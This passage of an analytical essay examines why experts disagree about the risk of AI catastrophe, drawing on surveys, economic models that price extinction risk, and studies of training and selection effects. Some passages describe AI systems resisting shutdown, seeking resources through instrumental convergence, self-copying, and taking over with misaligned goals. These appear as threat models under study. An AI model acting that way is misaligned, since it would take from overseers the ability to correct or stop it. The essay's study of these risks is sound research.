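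Respondents from the AGI conferences and from the most-cited list both did mainly technical work, so a large part of this difference lies within computer science and neighbouring fields. The Greek association and the most-cited list together produced only 55 responses, so at least 52 of the 107 responses from computer scientists must have come from the conferences, where people were far more worried.

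This makes any comparison between disciplines depend on who is in the sample. Suppose a person's answer depended only on where Müller and Bostrom had found them, and not on their field. Philosophers from the philosophy conference would average 18%. They would seem more worried about AI than computer scientists from the most-cited list, at 8%, but less worried than computer scientists from the AGI conferences, at 24%. Both differences would come from the sampling, not from training in philosophy.

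Müller and Bostrom did not report the results by discipline, though they put the raw answers online. An analyst could compare philosophers with computer scientists from the same conference, but the whole survey included only 20 philosophers, so the result would be very uncertain.

Response rates also affected the overall figure. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised one of the AGI conferences and hosted the other, so those respondents knew who was asking. They replied at much higher rates than the technical researchers. The survey's overall mean for an existential catastrophe was 18%, but it would be about 12% if each group were weighted by the number of people invited.

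Refusals may also have affected the results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the philosophy conference, declined to take part, replying that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents and obtained three more responses. They found no sign in these that non-respondents expected advanced AI later than respondents did, but three responses are too few to be conclusive.

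Computer scientists disagreed about this danger long before any of these surveys. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

### Why specialists give higher estimates

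Specialists may give higher estimates than superforecasters because they have studied how an AI system could acquire a harmful goal, resist shutdown or help someone build a weapon. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. If the mechanisms that specialists study are real, an estimate that starts from past frequencies will be too low.

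The other explanation is selection, since people who already fear that AI will kill everyone have a strong reason to spend their careers on the problem, while people who find the idea silly work on something else. Specialists will then give high estimates even if studying the subject changes nobody's mind. The tournament's recruitment could have added to this. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked people to begin by answering questions about their views on existential risk, so those with no interest in the subject had little reason to apply.

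If specialists give high estimates because they understand a mechanism, and not because worried people enter the field, they should be unusually worried about their own subject but not about others. The evidence is mixed. In figures that a reader quoted under the institute's announcement, nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, compared with 0.074% for superforecasters. That ratio of about seven is close to the ratio of eight for AI. Each group of specialists might understand its own danger, or each might consist of people who were already worried. But people in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. A general tendency to see the world as dangerous could explain that, but knowledge of machine learning can't.

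If specialists give higher estimates because they understand the mechanism, explaining it to an intelligent outsider should raise the outsider's estimate too. Participants in the tournament tried this for four months with little success. Because the format was awkward, this is only moderate evidence against the idea that knowledge of the mechanism explains the difference.

If selection affects estimates, experts recruited for their technical work rather than their interest in the danger should give lower ones. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey did, as did LEAP's experts. But these experts may also give lower estimates because they know less about the risks, since a leading authority on computer vision may not have studied how AI might cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety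 research were also the least concerned, which either explanation would predict.

A more direct test would ask experts to estimate each step toward catastrophe separately. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the probability of an AI catastrophe as the product of four component probabilities, and notes that nobody seems to have asked experts for the components. If specialists better understand how a catastrophe could happen, they should differ from superforecasters mainly on the steps that need technical knowledge, such as whether developers can control an advanced system. If they entered the field because they were worried, their estimates may be higher at every step, including those where computer scientists have no special knowledge, such as how governments would respond.

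LEAP's unpublished subgroup results could provide another test of whether technical knowledge or selection explains higher estimates, because the organisers recruited most of its economists and computer scientists for their academic work. If technical knowledge raises estimates, the computer scientists should give a higher chance of catastrophe than the economists when both assume rapid progress. If selection explains the difference, the two groups should give similar estimates, and the highest should come from people who already work on AI risk, whatever they studied.

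## What is counted as harm

Two experts who agree about everything AI will do can give different estimates of its harm if they count different losses or value the same losses differently. For example, if economists tended to count lost production and computer scientists tended to count lost lives and freedom, their answers to a survey question that didn't define harm would differ even if they expected the same future.

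### Output, welfare and lives

GDP measures only output, while welfare is how well off people are, including in ways that don't involve buying or selling. Non-market harms are those that national accounts do not record directly, such as the loss of life, health or autonomy (people's control over their own lives). A death reduces GDP mainly through the work the person would have done, so the death of a retired person barely affects it.

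Economists have a standard way to put a price on a small risk of death but no agreed price for autonomy or political freedom. GDP could keep rising even if AI made it impossible to remove a country's government.

Suppose two experts both expect AI to reduce output by 1% and to cause the same loss of privacy. The first thinks the lost privacy is as bad as losing 0.5% of output, and the second thinks it is as bad as losing 5%, so their estimates of the total welfare loss are 1.5% and 6%. If a survey question mentions only "the damage from AI", the first expert might report the output loss and the second the welfare loss, and their answers would be 1% and 6%. If the first instead reported the welfare loss and the second the output loss, their answers would be 1.5% and 1%, and the expert who cares more about privacy would seem less worried.

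Different ideas of what counts as harm may explain some of the disagreement in Nordhaus's climate survey, where people who expected more damage also tended to place more of it outside the national accounts. Among the AI surveys, this is most likely to affect those that let respondents judge for themselves what counts as "extremely bad". One researcher may include a permanent dictatorship and another only extinction. It should have little effect on forecasts of GDP, or on LEAP's question about the death of more than 10% of humanity, because respondents don't have to judge how bad an outcome is. The 2022 tournament also counted deaths, so the gap between its specialists and superforecasters must have some other cause.

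### The price of a small risk

Willingness to pay is the most that someone would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm. Economists use it to calculate the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, on average one of them will die. If each would pay $100 to remove that risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is a price for small reductions in risk, not the amount a person would accept to be killed.

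American agencies that set safety rules value a life at about $10 million or more. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to AI. Chad Jones also co-wrote the growth model in which AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. People could spread this cost over a decade or two, since they would be paying to protect all their remaining years.

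How much to spend also depends on how much good the spending does. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption, is about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, and *s* is also about 1.8%. These figures are deliberately cautious. In the main version of the model, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP, and it averages more than 8% when Jones varies his assumptions. Little or no spending is justified if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

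For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% from Covid-19. He admits that the analogy is limited, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

These calculations give no weight to future generations. Jones makes the case for large spending using ordinary economic methods and a lower risk than most AI researchers report. Economists who ignore an AI catastrophe because it is hard to see in a GDP forecast are therefore leaving out something their methods can include.

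### Discounting

Many losses from AI would occur decades from now, so their present value depends on the discount rate. Economists often calculate it with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + θ × g

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and ρ is the rate at which someone discounts future wellbeing simply because it comes later.

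Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and Groom (2023) compared philosophers' and economists' views on discounting and reported that the two groups agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons. For example, a hypothetical philosopher might set ρ at zero, because she thinks future people matter as much as present ones, and θ at 1.5. A hypothetical economist might set ρ at 1% and θ at 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year, both get a discount rate of 3% and would value the same future climate damage equally.

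The same philosopher and economist would disagree about extinction. If our descendants are richer than we are, an extra dollar is worth less to them, but their lives are not worth less, so only ρ, the rate of pure time preference, applies. The philosopher gives full weight to the wellbeing of people living a century from now, while the economist gives it a weight of about 37%. Agreement between two professions about climate policy is therefore weak evidence that they would agree about AI risk, and a survey that asked only for the final discount rate would miss the difference.

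### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year that people use it. He says that he made up the risk figure to show how the trade-off works. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01T). People should keep using the AI until

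value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly risk

The value of a year of life is again measured in years of consumption. A $10 million life with 40 years left is worth $250,000 a year, and Americans each consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is currently worth about six years of consumption. The right-hand side is 10% divided by 1%, or ten, so people should accept the gamble until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

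The value of life rises with wealth because rich people gain less from another dollar but have just as much life to lose. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling no matter how much people consume.

| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
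|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Among economists who agree completely about AI, one may therefore accept a 2% chance of extinction and another a 33% chance. Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to five, which is below the current value of life, so people should stop at once at every level of risk aversion in the table.

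The result also changes if AI helps people live longer. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that halving death rates would raise the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does, so someone who expects AI to cure diseases could reasonably accept a much higher risk than someone who expects it only to raise incomes.

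### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner allow for extinction long after AI takes over. In one of their scenarios, AI never takes over important decisions, and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the best scenario, AI takes over with goals that suit humans and can correct those goals as it learns, so the economy grows much faster and humanity survives. If the AI's goals are wrong from the start, humanity dies out immediately. If they are right at first but the AI can't correct them, extinction comes later. For example, the AI might ignore a pollutant whose danger nobody had foreseen, or it might stop working after people had become unable to run the economy without it.

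Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner who cared about everyone would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, ρ is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5. The planner would accept:

- a chance of immediate extinction of up to 0.28%
- certain extinction, if it came at least 196 years after the takeover
- a chance of up to 1.2% that the AI can't correct its goals, if this would cause extinction after 50 years and the risk of immediate extinction was 0.003%
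- no AI takeover at all, if the risk of extinction kept rising with consumption.

The first two limits are closely related. With risk aversion of 1.5, people are already so close to maximum wellbeing that faster growth adds only about 0.28% to the total. At a discount rate (ρ) of 3%, everything after year 196 also makes up about 0.28% of the total, so the planner would give up at most that much.

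These limits depend heavily on values. With risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With risk aversion of 2, the planner would accept a chance of only about 1 in 87,000. If the discount rate (ρ) is 0.2% instead of 3%, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 3,567 years away.

Growiec and Prettner's planner is much more cautious than Jones's, partly because it values life more highly. Jones chose his figures so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, which matches the value American agencies use. Growiec and Prettner's main case implies a value of about 430, because they set current consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. With Jones's value of six and everything else unchanged, their planner would accept a 16% chance of immediate extinction instead of 0.28%.

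Their other main conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, is less sensitive to this choice. With risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80%. Cuts this large seem impossible today, but with 30% annual growth, consumption would recover from an 87.5% cut in about seven years, so the result depends on that growth happening.

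### Objections to pricing extinction

The value of a statistical life is estimated from what people pay to reduce small risks, and it doesn't scale up to everyone's death. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80,000 trillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output. Jones mostly avoids this problem by using small probabilities, but the value placed on each life still comes from decisions about individual deaths.

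Growiec and Prettner point out that a shared risk may be worse than separate ones. If 8 billion people each take an independent 1% risk of death, about 80 million die and the rest can rebuild. If they all share a single 1% risk, there is a 1% chance that nobody survives. The expected number of deaths is the same, so the standard method gives both risks the same price, even though people may sensibly accept the first and refuse the second.

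Willingness to pay also leaves out future generations, who have no money to offer, and gives less weight to poor people, who can offer less than rich people although they have as much life to lose. Jones can add a term for future generations to his model, but he acknowledges that choosing its size raises difficult philosophical questions. One is whether a world with more happy people is better, or whether only average wellbeing matters. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner who counts total wellbeing subtracts the population growth rate from ρ, so growth of 1% a year would reduce a ρ of 3% to 2%.

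Other people refuse to name a price at all, for example because they believe that no increase in income could make up for the permanent loss of political freedom. If researchers treat these refusals as missing answers, they leave out some of the people who care most about the harm.

Economists can reply that governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing disasters, and that any such decision implies a price for a life, even if nobody states it. This is a good reason to make the calculation, but it doesn't show that $10 million is the right price when everyone's life is at stake.

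### One category for many kinds of loss

Saeri and colleagues (2026) put different kinds of harm on one scale in a Delphi study, a survey repeated in rounds with feedback. The 272 AI risk specialists who took part rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100% among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

On average, respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level if companies and governments take no extra precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

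The scale covers ten areas of harm. These are the top two levels in four of them:

| Area | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | up to 1 million deaths | more than 1 million deaths |
| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Democracy | institutions break down and an authoritarian government takes over | democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes permanent |
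| Privacy | surveillance becomes widespread | a total surveillance state, or worldwide loss of privacy |

At $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. A loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which would count as only severe on the scale. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

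The same figure on this scale can therefore describe very different expectations. With practical precautions, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and also 12% for environmental harm. Respondents may have imagined mass deaths from weapons and cyberattacks, but large financial losses or damaged ecosystems from environmental harm. Two people could also give the same 12% for a single risk when one has in mind a costly cyberattack that kills almost nobody and the other a million deaths. The published percentages don't show how much of the risk comes from each kind of harm.

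Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They needed a common scale to compare 24 risks, and a separate estimate for each of the ten areas would have made a long survey much longer. But readers can easily mistake the main result for a forecast of mass death. They also can't add up the probabilities of the risks to find the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same event could count under several risks.

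The scale also leaves out suffering by animals and AI systems. The organisers told respondents to adapt the human rights category when they rated risks to AI welfare, but many found this difficult, so the low ratings don't show that respondents thought the subject unimportant.

The risks that most concerned the specialists weren't always the ones rated most severe. When respondents named their top three concerns, excessive reliance on AI came eighth out of 24 risks, but it came twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may miss some of what respondents care about. The gap may also exist because everyone could name any risk as a top concern, but only people with relevant expertise rated its severity.

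### Asking about facts and values separately

Researchers can separate experts' predictions from their judgements of harm by first asking what will happen, in terms that don't depend on how bad respondents think it would be. Respondents would estimate the change in output, the number of deaths and the chance of specific political events, such as a large democracy cancelling national elections for ten years. Each kind of harm would have its own question and deadline.

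Researchers would then describe a fixed outcome in the survey, tell everyone to assume it is certain, and ask how much output they would give up to prevent it. That way, people who disagree about the chance of a dictatorship would still be valuing the same outcome. The permitted answers should include "No amount would be enough." Researchers would also need to ask about ρ and θ separately, and about whether future people count equally.

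With both sets of answers, researchers can combine one group's expectations with the other group's values. Suppose economists and computer scientists both expect AI to reduce output by 1%. Economists see a 2% chance that it also leads to a permanent dictatorship, which they consider as bad as losing 25% of output. Computer scientists see a 4% chance and consider it as bad as losing 50%. The expected welfare losses are:

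| | Economists' values | Computer scientists' values |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' expectations | 1.5% | 2% |
| Computer scientists' expectations | 2% | 3% |

The economists' estimate is 1.5% and the computer scientists' is 3%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the economists adopted only the computer scientists' expectations, their estimate would rise by 0.5 points. It would rise by the same amount if they adopted only the computer scientists' values. The other 0.5 points arise because the two differences multiply each other. Better evidence about AI could remove the disagreement over expectations, but the groups would still disagree about how bad a dictatorship is.

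Factual estimates can never be completely separated from value judgements. Few people have thought about how much income they would give up for political freedom, so their answers may depend on the wording as much as extinction estimates do. A factual description can also contain a value judgement, since people disagree about which governments are authoritarian. Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction in their results, treating disagreement about who is exposed to a risk as mostly factual and disagreement about who is responsible for preventing it as mostly a matter of values. Their severity ratings combine facts and values, because respondents had to estimate how likely an outcome was and often also decide which level of harm it belonged to.

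## Whether training, selection or employment causes the differences

If economists and computer scientists give different estimates, the difference could have arisen in at least four ways. Their degrees may have taught them to reason differently (training). They may have chosen their fields because they already thought differently (selection). They may have picked up the views of the people they work with (employment). Or one group may have come across arguments that the other hasn't (exposure).

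The cause of the differences affects what could change the estimates. A good briefing should close a gap that comes from exposure, but it would do much less if the two fields attract different kinds of people. Most surveys of professionals can't separate the causes because they record people's views many years after graduation but not earlier.

### How employers can create a gap

Suppose people who work in universities put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 4% on average, and people who work at companies put it at 10%. Economists and computer scientists with the same kind of employer give the same answers. However, 90% of the economists work in universities, compared with 50% of the computer scientists. (These numbers are invented.) The averages for the two professions are then:

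- economists: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.6%
- computer scientists: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% = 7%

Discipline has no effect on anyone's answer in this example, but a survey that reported only the two averages would show a gap of 2.4 percentage points. This is called confounding, and it happens here because the kind of employer differs between the professions and also affects the estimates. The usual remedy is to compare people with the same kind of employer, which removes the gap in this example.

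Comparing people with the same kind of employer can also hide a real difference. Suppose instead that people form their views before they take a job. Half of the computer scientists and a tenth of the economists put the risk at 10%, and everyone else puts it at 4%. Those who say 10% then join companies, and the rest stay in universities. The averages are again 4.6% for economists and 7% for computer scientists. There is again no gap between people with the same kind of employer, even though the professions disagreed before anyone was hired and employers changed nobody's mind.

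A single survey can't distinguish these two cases, because both would produce the same results. LEAP counts computer scientists who work at AI companies as industry staff, so it could miss a gap of the second kind when it compares computer scientists with economists.

### Studies of economics students

Researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Economics students often behave more selfishly than other students in experiments. This could be because studying economics makes people more selfish or because more selfish people choose to study it.

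Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Two players each choose in private whether to cooperate or defect. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they each earn less than if both had cooperated.

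Economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. After allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the game, Frank and colleagues still found a difference of about 17 percentage points. The difference almost vanished when players could promise each other that they would cooperate, even though nobody could enforce the promises.

To look for an effect of training, they compared students at different stages. When players couldn't make promises, the defection rates were:

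| | First two years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 29.8 points |

About two-thirds of the final gap already existed among the younger students. Selection may account for that part, although many of those students would have taken some economics by then. The rest of the gap appeared because students in other majors became more cooperative, while economics majors did not become less so. The study compared different students at each stage rather than following the same people through their degrees.

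Frank and colleagues followed students through one term in two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class. In September and again in December, students estimated how likely a business owner would be to tell a supplier about a billing error, and how likely a stranger would be to return a lost $100. They also said what they would do themselves. One of the economics teachers emphasised the prisoner's dilemma heavily, while the other, who specialised in the development of Maoist China, discussed it less.

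Answers moved towards dishonesty most often in the class that emphasised the prisoner's dilemma and least often in the astronomy class. The students weren't randomly assigned to their teachers, but the two economics classes had given almost the same answers in September. This comparison between classes is better evidence of a training effect than the comparison between year groups, and it is also closer to forecasting, because two of the four questions were about what someone else would do.

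Even so, one term is short, and the students may have answered with their recent lectures in mind. Conversable Economist's *Does Economics Make You a Bad Person* (2014) describes research in which people who had just read a snippet of economics condemned greed less strongly. Some effects may therefore need very little training and may not last.

In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) accepted that economics students seem less cooperative in what they say and how they play games, but thought their behaviour in real life was a better test. Replying in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) conceded that the evidence on cooperation was ambiguous, but maintained that economics training encourages people to think that others are motivated mainly by self-interest.

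*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) used records of real donations. University of Washington students could give money to two campaigning groups when they registered each quarter. The records covered 8,743 students, and about 10% gave to each group in a typical quarter, according to Bauman's article in The New York Times (2011). The records also contained each student's major and the dates of any economics courses, so Bauman and Rose could check whether giving changed after a course.

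Bauman and Rose (2011) found a selection effect among economics majors, who were less likely to donate than other students even before the effect of their courses was considered. They found a training effect only among students who took economics but majored in something else. This doesn't fit well with the idea that more training has more effect, since the majors had studied the most economics. The majors may already have given so little that courses could hardly reduce it, or students who choose economics may already agree with what it teaches.

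Critics objected that refusing to support these groups isn't selfish. Offsetting Behaviour describes one of the groups as a lobby for lower tuition and more student aid. Econlib (2011) quotes a critic who thought the study showed only that people who have learned the merits of capitalism don't fund its opponents. Bauman replied that economics students at the University of Zurich also gave less than others, although the money there went to students in need.

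The objection makes the study more relevant to forecasting. If a course changed students' opinion of what a lobby group achieves, it changed a belief about the world, which is more like a forecast than generosity is.

### From cooperation to forecasts

Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021), in *Economics Students*, measured values and beliefs separately. In 2010, they surveyed 600 students at the University of Granada, about a third of whom studied economics or business. In one question, they measured compassion by asking whether students worried more about people with less money than about their own finances. In another, they asked whether students believed that fewer people will be willing to work if unemployment benefits rise.

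Economics students were less compassionate than other students from their first year, and the difference didn't grow significantly among more senior students. On the question about unemployment benefits, the two groups didn't clearly differ in the first year but differed greatly later. Espín and colleagues conclude that selection explains the difference in values and training explains the difference in beliefs.

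If that is right, training could affect forecasts about AI, even though studies of giving mostly find selection effects. But the evidence is limited. Only about 60 of the economics students were in their first year, so the survey could easily have missed a difference that was already there. The difference between year groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The year groups were also made up of different students, so it may have arisen because people who disagreed with what they were taught dropped out.

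The belief about unemployment benefits is also a standard textbook claim. Textbooks have no equally settled answer about how AI will affect growth, so a forecaster has to decide which parts of economics apply. An economist who has learned that people follow incentives might expect companies to adopt AI quickly, because it saves money, and to neglect safety, because accidents partly harm other people. That economist would expect more growth and more danger than others do. An economist who thinks mostly about bottlenecks would expect less growth. So even if training were proven to change beliefs about self-interest, that wouldn't show whether it raises or lowers forecasts about AI.

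People also sacrifice something when they give or cooperate, but not when they make an honest forecast. Most of the studies involve undergraduates, whereas the economists in expert surveys have usually finished a doctorate and spent years in the profession. That extra training and experience could have a much larger effect, or reverse an early one.

### Who has met the arguments

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Respondents needed a published paper, graduate study in machine learning or a year of relevant work. The survey shows how much exposure to arguments can vary within a single field, but it can't show differences between disciplines because everyone in it worked on AI.

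Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters are loose, because the correlation between two linked beliefs could be as weak as 0.25. At that level, one belief explains only about 6% of the variance in the other, so many people must hold beliefs from both clusters.

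Participants also rated how well they knew several terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system designed to cure a disease and one designed to make money would both do better with more computing power, and neither could succeed if somebody switched it off. Both might therefore try to get resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody gave them those goals.

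Only 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of the term. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Of those who knew it, 29% thought future AI systems will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of the experts familiar with it, 15% thought humans can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar.

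Field suggests that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments about AI's dangers, rather than having rejected them. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Both could be true of the same person if a slight worry leads to reading that strengthens it.

The connection was also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risk. A few AI safety researchers could have produced much of it, because they know these terms and are far more worried than anyone else. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average responses to the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks were:

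| Safety researchers | University researchers | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The industry staff were slightly less worried than the university researchers, unlike in the invented example. But the published averages are consistent with groups of only about 14 industry staff and seven safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in which Field also took part.

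Field also ran an experiment, which is the best way to separate the two directions of causation. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

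Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing their final answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Few texts that take less than five minutes to read could change an expert's mind that much, so the experiment is weak evidence against an effect of exposure.

Supporters of the training view attribute naive extrapolation from graphs to AI researchers, but one AI researcher among the respondents complained that a text did this.

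A longer event did change people's estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University that lasted about an hour. Soares gave the talk, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

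Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This suggests that exposure mainly affects people who are new to the arguments. However, there was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may want to agree with him. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. Their median estimate at the start was already about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

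Before the event, people who knew more about the subject didn't give significantly different estimates from people who knew less. This differs from Field's result, and selection may explain why, since newcomers who attend such a talk are probably more worried than those who don't.

### Eight weeks of structured debate

If exposure explained most of the disagreement, people who had studied each other's arguments thoroughly should mostly agree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in April and May 2023, after the two sides in the 2022 tournament had not converged. They recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it.

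Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All eleven had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Many of this group joined on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

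| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. So the debate itself had even less effect than the medians suggest.

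Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the remaining gap. Exposure to the arguments could still matter for other people. The sceptics had already discussed AI risk for months in the tournament, so they were more like the experts in the Harvard audience than the newcomers there. The organisers had also chosen people because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than most.

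Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically useful cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected that by 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

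The groups also disagreed about catastrophes that some people would survive. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100 was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 40% and 30% for a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery.

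Participants looked for questions about the next few years whose answers would reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

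Rosenberg and colleagues think that more general beliefs lay behind much of the disagreement. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The sceptics' reasoning resembles the caution that Besiroglu attributes to economists. But most of these sceptics took part because of their forecasting records, whatever they had studied, so an economics degree evidently isn't the only source of such caution.

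For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people trust their peers to notice important new evidence, though a desire to fit in could have the same effect. Either would help explain how a workplace could shape its members' estimates even if they learned nothing about AI there.

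### What the disagreement is about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse expert interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, splitting each guest's argument into claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared guests who had reached opposing conclusions.

The guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes when they discussed existential risk and jobs. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the danger is manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks it is close to unavoidable. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests' disagreements about whether AI companions harm human relationships depended more on values and definitions.

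Values also played some part in the disagreements about jobs. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about a causal question, whether the labour market will recover without government help, but also about whether the benefits of the change justify the instability.

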